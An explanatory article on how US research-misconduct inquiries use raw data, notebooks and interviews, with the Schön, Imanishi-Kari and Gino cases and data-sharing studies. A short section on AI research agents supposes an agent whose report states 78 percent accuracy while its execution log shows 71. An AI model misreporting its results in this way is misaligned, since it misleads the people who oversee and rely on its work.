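# Raw Data, Lab Notebooks and Questioning in Research Misconduct Inquiries, and Their Counterparts for AI Research Agents

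## What a misconduct inquiry must prove and what evidence it uses

Research misconduct is the fabrication, falsification or plagiarism of research. When someone reports suspected misconduct, the researcher's own university or institute normally investigates, using two main kinds of evidence. One is the original record of the work, including raw data, laboratory notebooks, instrument files and drafts. The other is what the accused researcher and their collaborators say when investigators question them. Records can show that a published figure is not based on any measurement, but they are often much worse at showing why, so investigators ask the people involved and then have to check their answers against the records.

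AI systems now also run experiments and write up the results. Anyone who doubts such a result has a similar pair of sources, a record of what the system did and the system's own account of it, and must decide how far to believe the account. Institutions have dealt with the human version of this problem for decades. A US federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, sets out detailed procedures for it.

The regulation covers every institution that applies for or receives biomedical or behavioral research money from the Public Health Service, the group of US health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The Office of Research Integrity, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees it. The current version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), replaced a 2005 text and has applied to all covered institutions since January 1, 2026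 (Office of Research Integrity, 2026). The 2005 text still governs any allegation that an institution received before that date, unless the institution and the accused both choose the new version in writing.

### Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism

HHS defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. A researcher who writes down blood-pressure readings for patients nobody measured has fabricated data. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, so that the research record misrepresents the research. Leaving out three mice that weakened a trend, without disclosing it, can be falsification, and so can splicing an image. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. It does not include authorship disputes or the reuse of one's own text.

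The rule's examples of a "research record" include raw data, processed data, laboratory notebooks, grant proposals, progress reports, theses, lab meeting reports and journal articles. The term therefore covers both a notebook and the paper it ought to support, and much of an investigator's work consists of comparing one part of the research record with another. "Evidence" is a broader term that covers anything that tends to prove or disprove an alleged fact, including physical objects and testimony.

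### What the institution has to prove

A false number is not enough for a finding. Under the eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, an institution must establish three things:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The respondent, meaning the person accused, acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
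- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, meaning that it is more likely true than not. This is the usual standard in civil lawsuits and falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

State of mind is often hard to prove. The 2005 rule did not define "intentionally", "knowingly" or "recklessly". Under the 2024 rule, a person acts intentionally when they aim to carry out the act, knowingly when they are aware of it, and recklessly when they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), neither a departure from accepted practice nor a failure to take enough care establishes recklessness by itself. The respondent must have known of a risk in those particular circumstances. A lab head who never looks at a trainee's data is careless, but one who submits a paper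 after hearing twice that the data look invented is much closer to reckless.

Committees infer state of mind from emails written at the time, file metadata, successive versions of a manuscript or figure, and interviews. The Office of Research Integrity regards image manipulation as an affirmative act, which can support a finding that the conduct was intentional and knowing. It gives the same weight to falsifications that all favor one hypothesis, a pattern too extensive to have arisen any other way, and a motive such as satisfying a referee.

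Honest error and differences of opinion fall outside the definition of misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after commenters called it unnecessary, which leaves the question to guidance and committees. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends asking whether the supposed mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it happened once or recurs across papers and grant applications, and, where there are many errors, whether most of them moved the data toward the hypothesis. The respondent's behavior also matters, including whether they took reasonable steps to correct the data, or readily admitted a mistake but made no attempt to explain how it happened.

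The institution bears the burden of proving misconduct. It need not disprove honest error when there is no evidence of it, but it must consider any such evidence, whatever the source. The respondent must prove any affirmative defense, also by a preponderance of the evidence, and any mitigating factors that bear on penalties. These burdens overlap, because whoever decides the facts must also give "due consideration" to credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the institution has met its own burden. The sensible reading is that a respondent who cannot prove a mistake may still have shown enough to leave the institution's case short of "more likely than not."

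Other countries set different thresholds for misconduct. The guide that accompanies Australia's 2018 research code defines misconduct as a serious breach of the code that is intentional, reckless or negligent, and it lists failing to keep research records properly as an example of a breach. A lab head who was merely careless would not face a misconduct finding under the US rule, but could in Australia if the breach were serious enough.

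### From allegation to decision

A case begins with an assessment. The research integrity officer, who runs the institution's misconduct process, uses readily accessible information to decide whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, whether the regulation covers the work, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to point to possible evidence. If all three conditions are met, an inquiry must follow. The regulation generally covers only misconduct from the six years before the allegation, with an exception for respondents who keep citing or reusing the suspect material for their own potential benefit.

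At this point the institution must promptly sequester the records by obtaining all the research records and other evidence the proceeding needs, making an inventory and storing everything securely. The eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* requires the institution to obtain the records before or when it notifies the respondent, whenever possible, and to collect further items as they become relevant. A respondent who hears of the allegation first has a chance to alter or lose the evidence. Copies are acceptable if they are substantially equivalent as evidence, which helps when the data are on a microscope or sequencer that many people use. The institution must keep the material for seven years after the case ends.

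The inquiry is an initial review to decide whether the allegation needs a full investigation. The institution must make a good-faith effort to notify the respondent in writing by the time the inquiry starts, and it must finish the inquiry within 90 days unless circumstances call for longer. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Interviews* (2026) notes that interviews are optional at this stage. HHS had proposed making institutions transcribe every interview from the assessment onward. After commenters objected that this would be a burden and could discourage people from reporting misconduct, HHS limited the requirement to investigations. An inquiry cannot produce a finding of misconduct. The institution can close the case, for instance if it concludes that the respondent made an honest error, or move to an investigation if the allegation may have substance.

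In an investigation the institution no longer has a choice about questioning people. It must interview each respondent, each complainant (the person who made the allegation) and anyone else available whom it has reasonably identified as having relevant information, including witnesses the respondent names. eCFR rules govern the details:

- The institution records and transcribes every interview, and the interviewee may correct the transcript.
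- Any exhibit the interviewers show carries a number, and they refer to it by that number.
- The respondent may not attend the witnesses' interviews but must receive the transcripts.

The investigators must also examine all relevant records and pursue significant leads, including signs of misconduct in the respondent's other work. They have 180 days unless the Office of Research Integrity grants an extension.

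The respondent receives a draft report, with either copies of the evidence the committee considered or supervised access to that evidence, and has 30 days to comment. If the committee recommends a finding of misconduct, it must consider the merits of the respondent's explanation in its final report. A senior official, who cannot also be the research integrity officer, then decides. The institution sends the file to the Office of Research Integrity, which may make its own finding or direct the institution to fix deficiencies.

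A case can continue even if the respondent leaves the country or stops answering email. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Respondents* (2026) suggests that institutions document their attempts at contact, recover data and email from servers, interview other witnesses and, if necessary, issue findings on the evidence they have. An admission alone does not end a case. HHS requires a signed statement that specifies what the respondent fabricated, falsified or plagiarized and which records it affected. The institution must then explain how it determined that the admission covered the full scope of the misconduct.

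### When the records are missing

If an institution looks for a notebook and there isn't one, what it can conclude from the absence depends on which version of the rule applies.

The 2005 wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2022). Under it, missing records counted as evidence of misconduct if the institution proved that the respondent had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed records, passed up the opportunity to keep them, or kept them but failed to produce them in time. The institution also had to prove that this behavior departed significantly from accepted practice. Because the provision covered passing up the opportunity to keep records, an institution could use the lack of a proper notebook as evidence against a researcher who never kept one in a field where everyone does.

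The 2024 provision covers only two situations. Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the institution proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the respondent did so intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Failing to provide records is evidence of misconduct if the respondent claims to have them but refuses to hand them over on request. The provision no longer covers poor record-keeping or includes the separate test of significant departure. The table compares the two versions. Its 2005 column assumes that the institution has also proved the required state of mind and the departure from accepted practice.

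| What the respondent did | 2005 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly destroyed records after learning of the allegation | Evidence of misconduct | Evidence of misconduct |
| Knowingly destroyed records before learning of it | Evidence of misconduct | Not named |
| Recklessly destroyed records | Evidence of misconduct | Not named |
| Could have kept records but did not | Evidence of misconduct | Not named |
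| Kept records but produced them late | Evidence of misconduct | Not named |
| Claimed to have records but refused to provide them | Evidence of misconduct | Evidence of misconduct |

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a decision-maker draws against someone because evidence is missing. When HHS issued the rule, it explained that institutions may still draw one based on other facts where appropriate. A committee working under the new text can therefore hold a missing notebook against a respondent, but it has to justify doing so from the circumstances of the case because no provision spells out the inference.

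In both versions, missing records count as evidence but do not decide the case. The burden of proof stays with the institution, and a respondent without notebooks does not automatically have to prove that an experiment took place. The change probably helps honest but disorganized researchers most, though it may also help someone who discarded incriminating data before anyone complained.

### Research agents and the records they leave

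The Office of Research Integrity released guidance in August 2026 on misconduct proceedings that involve generative AI, including how to prove a case with more than the output of an AI detector. A research agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that does research itself rather than only assisting a researcher. It plans and runs experiments with software tools and writes up the results. For example, an agent asked whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate might write the code, start the training runs, read the scores, fix a bug, run everything again and produce a short summary or a full paper.

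A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools for actions such as running a command or editing a file. The model requests each action by writing a tool call. The harness executes the call, can log it, and returns the output to the model as text.

An agent's run can leave behind an execution log, some written reasoning and a work report. The execution log records tool calls and their outputs, and is written by the harness or the machine rather than the agent. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text the model produces while working out what to do, before it answers or acts. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and found. If the log contains an accuracy of 71 percent and the report gives 78, the log is the better place to start, much as an instrument file is a better guide to a measurement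 than a sentence in a paper. The written reasoning may contain an explanation for the difference, but the model composed that text too.

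## Asking human researchers for raw data and notebooks

A published paper contains only a small part of what its authors recorded. A clinical trial with 200 patients may appear as a table of averages, and a month of microscopy as one picture. Raw data are the records from before that reduction, such as an instrument's output file, an uncropped image or a spreadsheet with one row per patient. A laboratory notebook adds what the researcher did, when, and with which materials. Fields disagree about what counts as raw. *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) mentions a database of mouse behavior whose "raw data" are numbers, although the original observations are on video.

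### What the original records can show

Raw data sometimes show whether a reported result ever occurred. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California investigated its staff scientist Victor Ninov over the claimed detection of element 118. Raw data files had survived on tape and disk, and the investigating committee found no evidence in them of any of the events originally claimed, which nobody could have established from the paper.

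A notebook with reliable dates also gives the order of events, which papers usually rearrange into a logical argument. Suppose researchers report excluding two mice because of illness. If they recorded the illness a week before anyone analyzed the results, the exclusion looks sound. If they first recorded it the day after those two mice spoiled a trend, the exclusion looks much worse. Notebooks can also contain discarded runs that a reader of the paper wouldn't know to ask about. A researcher may have run a test nine times and published only the run that worked, sometimes for a good reason, such as a failed control in the other eight.

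Tables of individual values also make invented numbers easier to recognize, because people who make up data tend to copy, repeat and round. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports that the median spreadsheet supplied by authors had 4,559 cells, while a paper on a clinical trial typically gives ten averages with their spreads, for five baseline variables such as age and weight. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, colored the cells by value to expose repeated blocks, examined the digits after the decimal point separately, and simulated how often chance would produce a run of identical values. In one spreadsheet, sequences of numbers recurred down the columns for one treatment group, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Three other trials, all from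 one team, shared some participants, whose age, height or weight differed between trials.

### What happens when someone asks

Miyakawa edits the journal *Molecular Brain* and handled 180 manuscripts between 2017 and September 2019. For 41 of them, Miyakawa asked for raw data before review. The request covered complete images and the individual numbers behind each statistical test. Authors withdrew 21 of the manuscripts without providing anything. Of the 20 that came back, Miyakawa rejected 19 because the data were insufficient and accepted one after review.

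Of those 19, nine came with partial data or none. In seven, the raw data did not match the results in the manuscript, and in two Miyakawa found duplicated images or improper cutting and pasting. Of the 18 manuscripts with western blots, which show a protein as a dark band on a membrane, 11 lacked the complete membrane or the markers that indicate a protein's size.

Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data never existed, and that may well be right, but the withdrawals cannot establish it. Miyakawa had asked for raw data only when the results looked "too beautiful to be true", so the 41 manuscripts are not a fair sample of what the journal receives. In the same letter, Miyakawa also demanded exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests, and authors could avoid all this work by choosing a less demanding journal. Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. Miyakawa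 requested the data for 12 of them, which were in journals whose policies require or recommend sharing data on request. Ten author groups did not answer, one declined, and one sent a single sample per condition instead of six. The seven mismatches are stronger evidence than any of the silences, although even a mismatch can result from carelessness.

Most requests for raw data go unanswered. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) started with every article that 333 open-access BioMed Central journals published in January 2019 and contacted the authors who had stated in print that they would share their data. According to Metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, 254 of the 1,792 authors replied and 123, about 7 percent, provided the data. *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (The Publication Plan, 2022)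 lists obstacles including a lack of patient consent or ethical approval for sharing, a move to another project or institution, and misplaced data. None of these implies fabrication, and the 1,538 authors who never replied gave no reason.

Researchers are much more likely to share data when the person asking is deciding whether to publish their paper. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, *Anaesthesia* requested anonymized data on individual patients for every randomized trial it sent for peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that 59 of 68 groups (87 percent) supplied the data, though most of their manuscripts had no statement about data availability. One group refused on ethical grounds, one wanted its paper accepted first, and one withdrew its paper. Six groups reported errors in their own manuscripts as soon as they received the request, before anyone had checked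 their data.

These studies differ in field, year and type of data, so the gap between 7 and 87 percent can't be attributed to incentives alone. Still, the gap is a good reason to infer little when a researcher doesn't answer a stranger's email asking for data. Failing to produce data for an editor who is about to decide on the paper is somewhat stronger evidence of a problem. An institution conducting a misconduct inquiry is in a better position than a stranger or an editor, because it can sequester the records itself and can sometimes count a refusal as evidence.

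### How much more false data the spreadsheets revealed

Carlisle's study is the best available measure of what an examiner gains from seeing the data. Carlisle examined 526 randomized trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020 and found false data in 73. "False" covered duplicated figures or rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. Carlisle called 43 of these trials "zombies", meaning that their false data were bad enough to justify retraction if they had already been published.

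Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which individual patient data were available (43.8 percent) and in 6 of the 373 trials without such data (1.6 percent). The detection rate was about 27 times higher with individual patient data. The paper reports this gap as an odds ratio of 47, which is larger because odds compare false trials with sound ones (67 to 86, against 6 to 367) and grow faster than percentages when a problem is common.

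The trials with spreadsheets were more likely to contain false data in the first place, so we can't conclude that access to data makes an examiner 27 times better at finding it. Until March 2019 Carlisle requested spreadsheets for only 16 of 314 trials, mainly ones that already looked suspicious. After that the journal requested them routinely from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, India and Egypt.

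Comparing all trials before the policy change with all trials after it removes much of this selection. The share with false data rose from 12 of 314 to 61 of 212, a ratio of 7.5. Carlisle's country table also allows a narrower comparison using only trials from China. Of these, 8 of 47 came with a spreadsheet before the change and 48 of 49 did afterwards.

| Comparison | Less access to patient data | More access | Ratio |
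|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without and with patient data | 6 of 373 (1.6%) | 67 of 153 (43.8%) | 27 |
| All trials before and after March 2019 | 12 of 314 (3.8%) | 61 of 212 (28.8%) | 7.5 |
| Trials from China before and after March 2019 | 4 of 47 (8.5%) | 23 of 49 (46.9%) | 5.5 |

A ratio between five and eight is a safer estimate of what routine requests achieved. Carlisle found no separate effect of the date in a model that accounted for whether patient data were available, which is evidence against trials having become worse in 2019 for some unrelated reason.

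In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) revisited 209 of the trials from the later period. All 35 that deserved retraction were among the 138 with patient data, and nobody had detected any among the other 71. This supports Carlisle's result but is not independent of it, because the team relied on the journal's original investigations. Screening the published averages is a poor substitute for checking patient data, because 61 of Carlisle's 73 false trials had baseline figures that looked statistically unremarkable.

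Carlisle decided which data were false, and Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, notes that Carlisle gave no measure of how far a second examiner would have agreed. Carlisle concedes that suspicion of certain countries may have reinforced itself. Ioannidis nevertheless thinks the rates for the 153 trials are probably too low, because Carlisle could catch only crude manipulation, such as large blocks of pasted data. Carlisle missed some of the crude cases too. *Anaesthesia* published one trial in March 2019 after five revisions and only then obtained its spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. Carlisle found the copied segments by sorting the rows by age, height and weight, in an analysis that took more than 24 hours.

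### Jan Hendrik Schön: findings without raw data

Jan Hendrik Schön published a series of high-profile papers on superconductivity and molecular electronics while working as a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. Managers learned of some problems with this work in autumn 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. In early 2002, physicists noticed that graphs in three papers looked alike, as Durrani (2002) recounts in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*. In late May, Bell Labs appointed a committee of five scientists, chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University.

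The committee narrowed the accusations to 24. Some were that Schön had used the same data to represent different materials or devices. Others were that his results were too precise for a real experiment or contradicted known physics. The committee asked for the raw data behind some of the papers, sent questionnaires to every coauthor, and interviewed Schön and three principal coauthors.

Bell Labs' *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) found that Schön had not systematically kept proper laboratory records. He had deleted virtually all the raw data files, reportedly because his old computer lacked the memory to hold them. The devices had been damaged or Schön had thrown them away, so no one could repeat a measurement on them. Key processing equipment no longer produced the exceptional results that had made many of the experiments possible.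 Schön had done nearly all the fabrication, measurement and data processing alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. The committee concluded that it could not directly confirm or refute the scientific claims.

The committee did have electronic drafts of many of the papers. These drafts contained the processed data files that Schön had used to plot the figures, so the committee could compare curves number by number. The comparison showed that a set of measurements labeled as one material had also appeared as another. At least one of the labels had to be wrong, whatever the lost raw files contained, because one measurement cannot come from two different experiments.

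The committee also had to judge intent. Where one whole data set had replaced another, Schön accepted in many cases that the data were wrong, but said this could have been an honest mistake. The committee answered that such frequent mistakes suggested a deeper problem, and found at least "reckless disregard for the sanctity of data". Other figures reused single curves or pieces of curves, or presented mathematical functions as measurements. Schön admitted to many of these and said he had wanted a more convincing picture of behavior he had really observed. The committee called this misconduct even if the behavior was real. In a figure on superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, identical curves appeared several times. Schön agreed that the data were invalid and could not explain where they had come from.

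The committee found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations, and it cleared all his coauthors of misconduct. It found six other allegations troubling but the evidence for them not compelling, and the remaining two had no clear relationship to publications. The committee wrote that Schön's failure to keep the raw files compounded the problem, but it based its findings on contradictions among the surviving data. Bell Labs fired him in September 2002.

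### Thereza Imanishi-Kari: notebooks without a standard

Investigators had far more original material in the case of Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and still failed to prove their charges. In 1986 she published a paper in the journal *Cell* with the biologist David Baltimore and four others. It reported that inserting a gene into mice changed the antibodies that the animals' own genes produced. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, then found 17 notebook pages that seemed inconsistent with the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT, and a panel for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewed the dispute and found errors but no misconduct.

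A congressional subcommittee asked the US Secret Service, whose document examiners usually work on currency and identity papers, to analyze the notebooks. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity concluded that Imanishi-Kari had intentionally fabricated and falsified data. The office and HHS proposed to bar her from federal grants and contracts for ten years. She appealed, and a panel of two members of the HHS Departmental Appeals Board and an independent scientist heard witnesses over six weeks and examined more than 70 original notebooks. In *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), the panel rejected every charge.

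Most of the forensic work concerned one notebook, known as I-1. Many of its pages had pasted-in strips of "counter tape", printouts from machines that measure radioactivity in samples. The dispute was over when the machines had printed the tapes and when Imanishi-Kari had written the pages. The tests gave no reason to doubt that the tapes were genuine printouts.

| Evidence | What the investigators inferred | Why the panel discounted it |
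|---|---|---|
| Color of the tape | Green tapes dated 1985 were really older, because no other notebook had green tape dated after January 1984 | The examiners had only some of the notebooks from those years, and a laboratory could go on using old rolls |
| Printer type and ribbon ink | The green tapes matched tapes from earlier years and not others from 1985 | Two printers had nearly identical type, staff swapped printers without recording it, and thousands of ribbons could share one ink formula |
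| Pad paper and ballpoint ink | Pages dated two years apart came from the same pad and pen | The tests could rule out a shared pad or pen but could not identify one |
| Impressions left by writing on the page above | A page dated 1986 was written before one dated 1984 | Loose pages in a neat stack leave the same marks |
| Statistical patterns | Some sets of counts were invented | The Office of Research Integrity had not shown that its assumptions about randomness fitted these experiments |

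A more basic problem was that the examiners wrongly believed Imanishi-Kari had written up I-1 in date order as she did the experiments. They apparently got this idea from an ambiguous letter from her former lawyer. She had kept tapes loose or in folders, pasted them onto pages when she needed them or could no longer stand the mess, and estimated many dates afterwards. She put the pages into a binder only in 1988, on a lawyer's advice, before giving them to the NIH. Other witnesses confirmed these habits. Evidence that she wrote a page in 1986 therefore did little to show that the data on it were not from 1984.

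The examiners also needed a standard for a normal notebook, so they used notebooks from other MIT researchers, 26 at first and eventually about 60. Some were bound volumes with numbered pages, while others were folders of loose paper with undated scraps. The panel found no norm, and most of the oddities in I-1, such as cut tapes and altered dates, also appeared to some degree in notebooks that nobody had questioned.

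The panel was right not to accept the Secret Service's argument that its tests were convincing in combination, even though each was weak alone. Several weak clues can together make an innocent explanation very unlikely if they are independent, but most of these depended on the same belief about when the pages should have been created. The ink and type comparisons also relied on the assumption that similar-looking tapes came from the same printer.

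It also considered motive. Most of the supposedly fabricated data never appeared in the *Cell* paper, and many of the suspect results were messy or unhelpful to its conclusions. The government's own expert had testified that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are too sharp.

One of the charges against Imanishi-Kari shows how hard it is to judge discarded runs, even with access to the notebooks. A figure in the paper showed a chemical probe, BET-1, distinguishing well between two types of antibody. The notebooks also contained runs in which the probe performed badly, and the Office of Research Integrity called leaving them out falsification. The panel found that the figure accurately reported particular experiments. The NIH scientists had examined many other runs and judged most of them adequate, but they required a correction because the text overstated how specific the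 probe was. Imanishi-Kari had nothing to gain from the overstatement, since a less specific probe would have hidden some of the effect the paper reported.

The panel did not certify every page as authentic. It acknowledged that some anomalies might never be fully explained and that no hearing can completely rule out improper action. It also refused to fault Imanishi-Kari for being unable to explain each anomaly, because an innocent person may not know why the ink on two printouts differed years earlier.

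An internal contradiction is much better evidence of misconduct than an untidy or unusual record. The committee investigating Schön could prove misconduct even though he had destroyed nearly all his records, because the same numbers appeared under incompatible labels. The case against Imanishi-Kari depended on knowing what an honest notebook from her laboratory would have looked like, which nobody could establish.

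### Late notebooks, poor records and AI-generated data

A notebook page shows what someone wrote more reliably than when they wrote it. Imanishi-Kari had an innocent reason for assembling pages late, but a dishonest researcher can do the same, and a handwritten date proves little unless something outside the notebook confirms it. Digital files have a similar weakness. Ioannidis points out that the data set a researcher shares is a final version that may have gone through dozens of rounds of cleaning or manipulation since the first entries.

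Poor records are too common among honest researchers to count as a sign of fraud. *Imagining the “open” university* recounts that when a replication project in cancer biology asked for original data, many authors were willing to help but had trouble finding the data. Even the Secret Service examiners in the Imanishi-Kari case had incomplete worksheets for their ink tests, and one testified that he sometimes relied on his own "cryptic" notes. The panel did not doubt the examiners' honesty, and took the worksheets as a reminder that technical records are often unclear to everyone except the person who made them, and after some years to that person too.

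AI has made convincing raw data easier to fake. Chemistry papers use spectra, a kind of graph, to identify substances. According to *How AI will end science fraud* (Schneider, 2026), a post on Leonid Schneider's research integrity blog, fabricators used to spend hours stitching spectra together in graphics software, but AI tools can now generate flawless data from nothing, including the raw data. The post makes allegations about particular papers and does not report the outcome of a formal investigation. *Studien mit KI gefälscht* (Pejakovic, December 2026) reported on a study, possibly faked with AI, that had more than 2,000 citations. Neither source indicates how often this happens, so they are better evidence that the technique is available than that it is widespread.

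Even so, generating data with software weakens the kind of check that Carlisle used. Pasted blocks and repeated sequences come from filling in a spreadsheet by hand, and software that draws new values for every patient need not produce them. Schneider notes that AI can also search for tiny duplications in spectra, but a spectrum generated from scratch may not contain any.

Passing statistical tests does not prove that a data set came from honest work. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) objected to an earlier claim that readers could generally treat the trials in certain spine journals as genuine because their numbers showed no sign of fraud. It argued that such tests can reveal that something is wrong with a publication, but that only an investigation can find out why, and that nobody should infer the absence of fraud from them. Now that fabricating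 data takes little effort, an investigator who receives a tidy spreadsheet from the respondent has more reason to compare it with copies the respondent could not have edited, such as files still on the instrument, server backups or the patients' own hospital records.

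## Questioning the accused and their collaborators

Server backups and instrument files can show that a number changed between measurement and publication, but often not who changed it. A file's properties may list a user account that several people shared, or a professor whose assistants prepared every spreadsheet. Investigators therefore have to ask who ran the experiment, who cleaned the data, who had the passwords, and when each person learned that something was wrong.

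The answers also give investigators something to check. A respondent's claim that an assistant must have miscoded the file is too vague to check until the respondent says which assistant and at what stage. Investigators can then find the assistant's own copy. If it already contains the error, the respondent may be innocent, and if it doesn't, that explanation fails.

People inside a laboratory may also notice trouble before outsiders see the records. Harvard's investigation of the psychologist Marc Hauser began when research assistants and a graduate student questioned procedures in his lab, according to Harvard Magazine's *Newspaper offers details of Marc Hauser lab investigation* (2010). *Report Outlines HMS Researcher Misconduct*, by Rossner and Sebenius, describes another Harvard case, in which the medical school combined information from a stem cell researcher's colleagues with searches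 of hard drives. Interviews yield much less when a researcher worked alone, as Schön did at Bell Labs.

### Francesca Gino: explanations that investigators could test

Francesca Gino was a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty. In autumn 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three business school professors who examine published research, contacted the school about four papers she had co-authored between 2012 and 2020. The school also received an anonymous complaint and opened an inquiry three days later (Isaac, *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino*). A full investigation followed in May 2022. Three professors from the school interviewed Gino and six of her collaborators, reviewed the sequestered files and used an outside forensic firm (Byrne, 2024, *Harvard Business School’s Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino*).

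The firm compared the published data for one study in each paper with an earlier version. Two of the earlier versions came from Qualtrics, the online platform that had collected the survey answers. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) summarizes what the firm found. Gino was by then suing the three, who write the Data Colada blog, but their figures come from the retraction requests that Harvard sent to journals.

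| Paper | Earlier version | What had changed by publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, on signing an honesty pledge | A research assistant's file | 52 percent of responses contained entries that someone had modified without apparent cause |
| 2014, on cheating and creativity | An older spreadsheet, last saved by Gino according to its properties | Cheaters and non-cheaters differed on a word-association test only in the published data |
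| 2015, on arguing against one's own view | Qualtrics files | A strong effect appeared that was absent from the originals, and 25 observations had no identifiable source |
| 2020, on professional networking | Qualtrics file | 168 participants had altered scores |

In all four studies the changes strengthened the result that the authors had predicted.

Gino offered the committee two kinds of explanation. One was honest error, probably by research assistants who coded or cleaned the data. The other was that somebody else had tampered with the files.

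The firm could test the tampering claim directly with data from the 2020 study. Participants had rated how "dirty" or "inauthentic" a networking event would make them feel, and had also described their feelings in their own words. These descriptions were distinctive enough for the firm to match each person across the two files. The ratings of moral impurity differed in 104 rows. The published ratings were higher in 88 of these, all in the group that the authors expected to feel worse, and lower in the other 16, all in the group expected to feel better.

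Gino suggested that the published file might be the genuine one, and that someone with her password had altered the Qualtrics version. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) tested this by comparing the ratings in both files with what participants had written. One participant had written that the event felt "dirty". The Qualtrics file showed that person giving the highest possible rating on every item, and the published file showed the lowest. Across the altered rows, worse ratings went with more negative words in the Qualtrics file and with more positive words in the published one. If Gino's suggestion were right, the intruder would have replaced ratings that contradicted the participants' words with ratings that matched them. Simmons is one of the people Gino sued, but anyone can repeat the test because Data Colada has posted the data and code.

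Honest error also doesn't easily explain 104 changes that all favored one hypothesis. Byrne (2024) argues in *What Harvard Business School's Investigation Report On Francesca Gino Failed To Reveal* that the committee mistook ordinary data cleaning for fabrication. In one study, for example, a formula had replaced participants' faulty arithmetic, and in another, people who had not followed instructions had been dropped. Cleaning may well account for some discrepancies of that kind, but it doesn't explain why anyone would change a rating from 7 to 1.

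For the 2012 paper, Gino named a co-author, Nina Mažar, as the most likely culprit and said the motive was a quarrel among the authors. The committee read many of their emails and found tension in the group, but none between Gino and Mažar. Mažar told The Harvard Crimson that the claims had "no basis in reality". The committee thought it highly implausible that bad actors had falsified four separate studies, and Gino's insistence on this theory led it to doubt her other statements too.

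Later evidence suggests that the research assistant did not cause the anomalies in the 2012 paper. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, another post by one of the defendants, describes a report by Harvard's forensic expert in the lawsuit. The assistant emailed the finished data to Gino on a Friday in July 2010, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants instead of 98 and many altered values. Nine days after that, the assistant happened to send the same data again, still without the anomalies. An assistant who had altered the data would be unlikely to keep using the clean version. Simonsohn concludes that only Gino had time to make the changes. The timeline clears the assistant fairly convincingly, but it can't by itself rule out another person with access to Gino's computer.

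None of the witnesses had seen Gino manipulate data, and all told the committee they had never doubted the studies. One co-author, Adam Galinsky of Columbia Business School, added that he had taken his name off other projects when he had suspicions, but had never had reason to do so with Gino. This gives his testimony some weight, because it shows he was willing to act on a doubt. But a co-author who receives a finished data file may be unable to tell that someone altered it.

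Gino also objected to how the committee questioned people. She could not put questions to the witnesses or contact her co-authors and assistants during the investigation, and much of the work was about ten years old. Byrne (2023) reports her complaint that the committee interviewed only two of the more than 300 research assistants she had listed. Whether the committee interviewed the assistants who handled these four data sets matters more than how many it interviewed in total.

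The committee found misconduct on all five allegations, unanimously on four. One member thought the burden of proof had not been met on the fifth, which concerned changes to the description of a procedure in drafts of the 2012 paper. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*).

In early November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard, without a trial, on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit. He wrote that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider her contract claim. She argues, among other things, that the finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files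 that Harvard's own expert disputed (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

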